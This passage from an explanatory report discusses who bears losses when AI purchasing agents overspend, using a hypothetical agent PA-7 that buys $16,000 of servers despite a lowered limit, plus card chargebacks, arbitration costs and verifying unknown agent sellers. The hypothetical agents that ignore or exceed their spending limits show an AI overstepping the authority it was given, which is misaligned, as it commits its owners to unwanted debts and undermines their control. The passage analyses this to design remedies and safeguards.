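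The Wednesday entry is therefore much less useful against the seller than the effort of proving it would suggest. Even if the buyer shows beyond doubt that it lowered the limit before the deal, the seller had no way of knowing that. The entry would be more useful in a claim against whoever supplied PA-7, if that supplier had promised that the agent would respect changes to its limit.

### Cancelling, returning or arbitrating

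A cooling-off period would be the simplest way to undo the deal. EU law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but businesses ordinarily have no such right. This buyer would have a cooling-off period only if the marketplace's terms or the seller provided one.

Suppose that, under the terms, every large purchase becomes final only after 24 hours. The manager objected less than four hours after PA-7 accepted, so she could cancel free of charge. The seller, however, would have to keep eight servers off the market for a day. Buyers could also abuse the rule, for example by having an agent reserve servers from five suppliers and keep only the cheapest. A modest cancellation fee would discourage that, and it seems fair for the buyer to pay one when it made the mistake.

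If the buyer refused the servers, the seller could resell them and claim the shortfall. If it resold them for $14,500 and spent $300 on the resale, its damages would be $1,800 ($16,000 − $14,500 + $300). Suppose also that a late cancellation costs 10% of the price and that each side's share of an arbitrator's fee is $1,000.

| What the buyer does | What it pays | Servers it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole order | $16,000 | 8 |
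| Cancels within a free 24-hour period | $0 | 0 |
| Cancels later for a 10% fee | $1,600 | 0 |
| Refuses the order and loses in arbitration | $2,800 | 0 |
| Keeps five servers and pays 10% to cancel three | $10,600 | 5 |

If there is no free period, the last option looks like the best settlement. The buyer gets the $10,000 of equipment it meant to authorise and pays $600 for its mistake, and the seller keeps most of the sale. The manager would have to approve the extra $600 herself, because it would take PA-7 over its limit again.

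Arbitration would mainly change who decides and how quickly. Reid and colleagues recommend that a marketplace specify in advance its arbitrators, its standard of evidence and the cancellation periods for large commitments. Its terms should also set out how to interpret a disputed agreement, because otherwise each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly. An arbitrator would normally apply the same contract as a court, so the buyer is unlikely to escape the deal just because the hearing is private. Arbitrators also work at human speed, so the seller may have shipped the servers and hired a subcontractor to install them before they rule.

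The seller might want more than money. Cranefield and Oren cite four remedies that the public expects when a service fails: correcting the error, compensating those it harmed, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The buyer could easily provide the guarantee here by changing PA-7 to check its limit before every acceptance, and the marketplace could suspend the agent until the buyer had done so.

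### If a consumer had paid by card

People who pay by card have a way to get their money back without the seller's cooperation, and they can increasingly use it for purchases made by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues say launched in Australia in January 2026, lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to pay. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each see that an agent made the payment. Visa has launched a similar service.

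Suppose Omar tells an agent to buy a laptop for no more than $1,000, and it spends $1,600 on his Visa card. Visa's rules divide disputes into four groups: fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. Omar would complain to his bank, which could reclaim the money from the shop's bank. The shop could contest this, and if the two banks could not agree, Visa would decide. Omar's bank has 120 days to start most kinds of dispute.

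If the laptop never arrived or did not match its description, Omar would have a good case. His actual complaint, that the agent overspent, fits the rules badly. The fraud category is for payments that the cardholder did not authorise or take part in, but Omar gave the agent his card. The processing category covers charges for the wrong amount, but the shop charged what the agent had agreed to pay. He could dispute the charge if he returned the laptop and the shop refused a refund that its policy promised. So the shop's returns policy may be his best protection against an agent that overspends.

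US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase is not unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the $50 limit did not apply because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily. A bank could make the same argument about Omar's agent.

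A card has one advantage that PA-7 lacked, because the bank approves each payment when it happens. If Omar could set a $1,000 limit with his bank, the bank would decline the $1,600 payment regardless of the limit the agent was using. If the server buyer had given PA-7 a company card and the manager had lowered its limit at the bank, the payment would have failed on Thursday. But PA-7 would already have accepted the seller's terms, so the seller might still claim its $1,800 unless the marketplace treated deals as final only after payment went through.

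### When nobody knows who the seller is

Now suppose PA-7 finds its supplier on the open internet rather than through a marketplace. It pays $16,000 by bank transfer, and no servers arrive. The buyer has a complete, signed record of the negotiation, but the signature proves only that the same unknown party held the key throughout. The buyer would probably win in court if it could identify the supplier.

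The technical standards for giving agents a verifiable identity already exist, but according to Reid and colleagues, there is no widely trusted body to issue the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. The comparison suggests that agent credentials could be inexpensive, but a basic website certificate shows only that someone controls a web address, and fraudsters can get one as easily as anyone else. A buyer that wants its money back needs to know which company or person is behind the agent, and checking that takes more work.

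In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) reports that several identity organisations are building ways to verify agents and to obtain human approval for their actions. One is GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identification codes. A credential linked to such a code would be more useful to the buyer than one linked to a web address, because the code leads to a registered business. Such a credential would not help with agents that people run on their own computers, because there is no obvious organisation to issue these agents an identity and nobody can force the people running them to obtain one.

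Reputation scores are a weak substitute. A seller with a bad score can return under a new name, and one person can create many agents that praise one another. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, that linked its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

The buyer's best protection is therefore in how it pays. It could use a card, which would let it dispute the payment if the servers did not arrive, although the card network would still need a bank to take responsibility for the seller. It could place the money with an escrow service, a neutral firm that pays the seller only after the goods arrive. Insurance might cover some of the remaining losses. The buyer could also forbid PA-7 from spending more than a few hundred dollars with anyone it cannot identify, provided that PA-7 checks the limit before paying.
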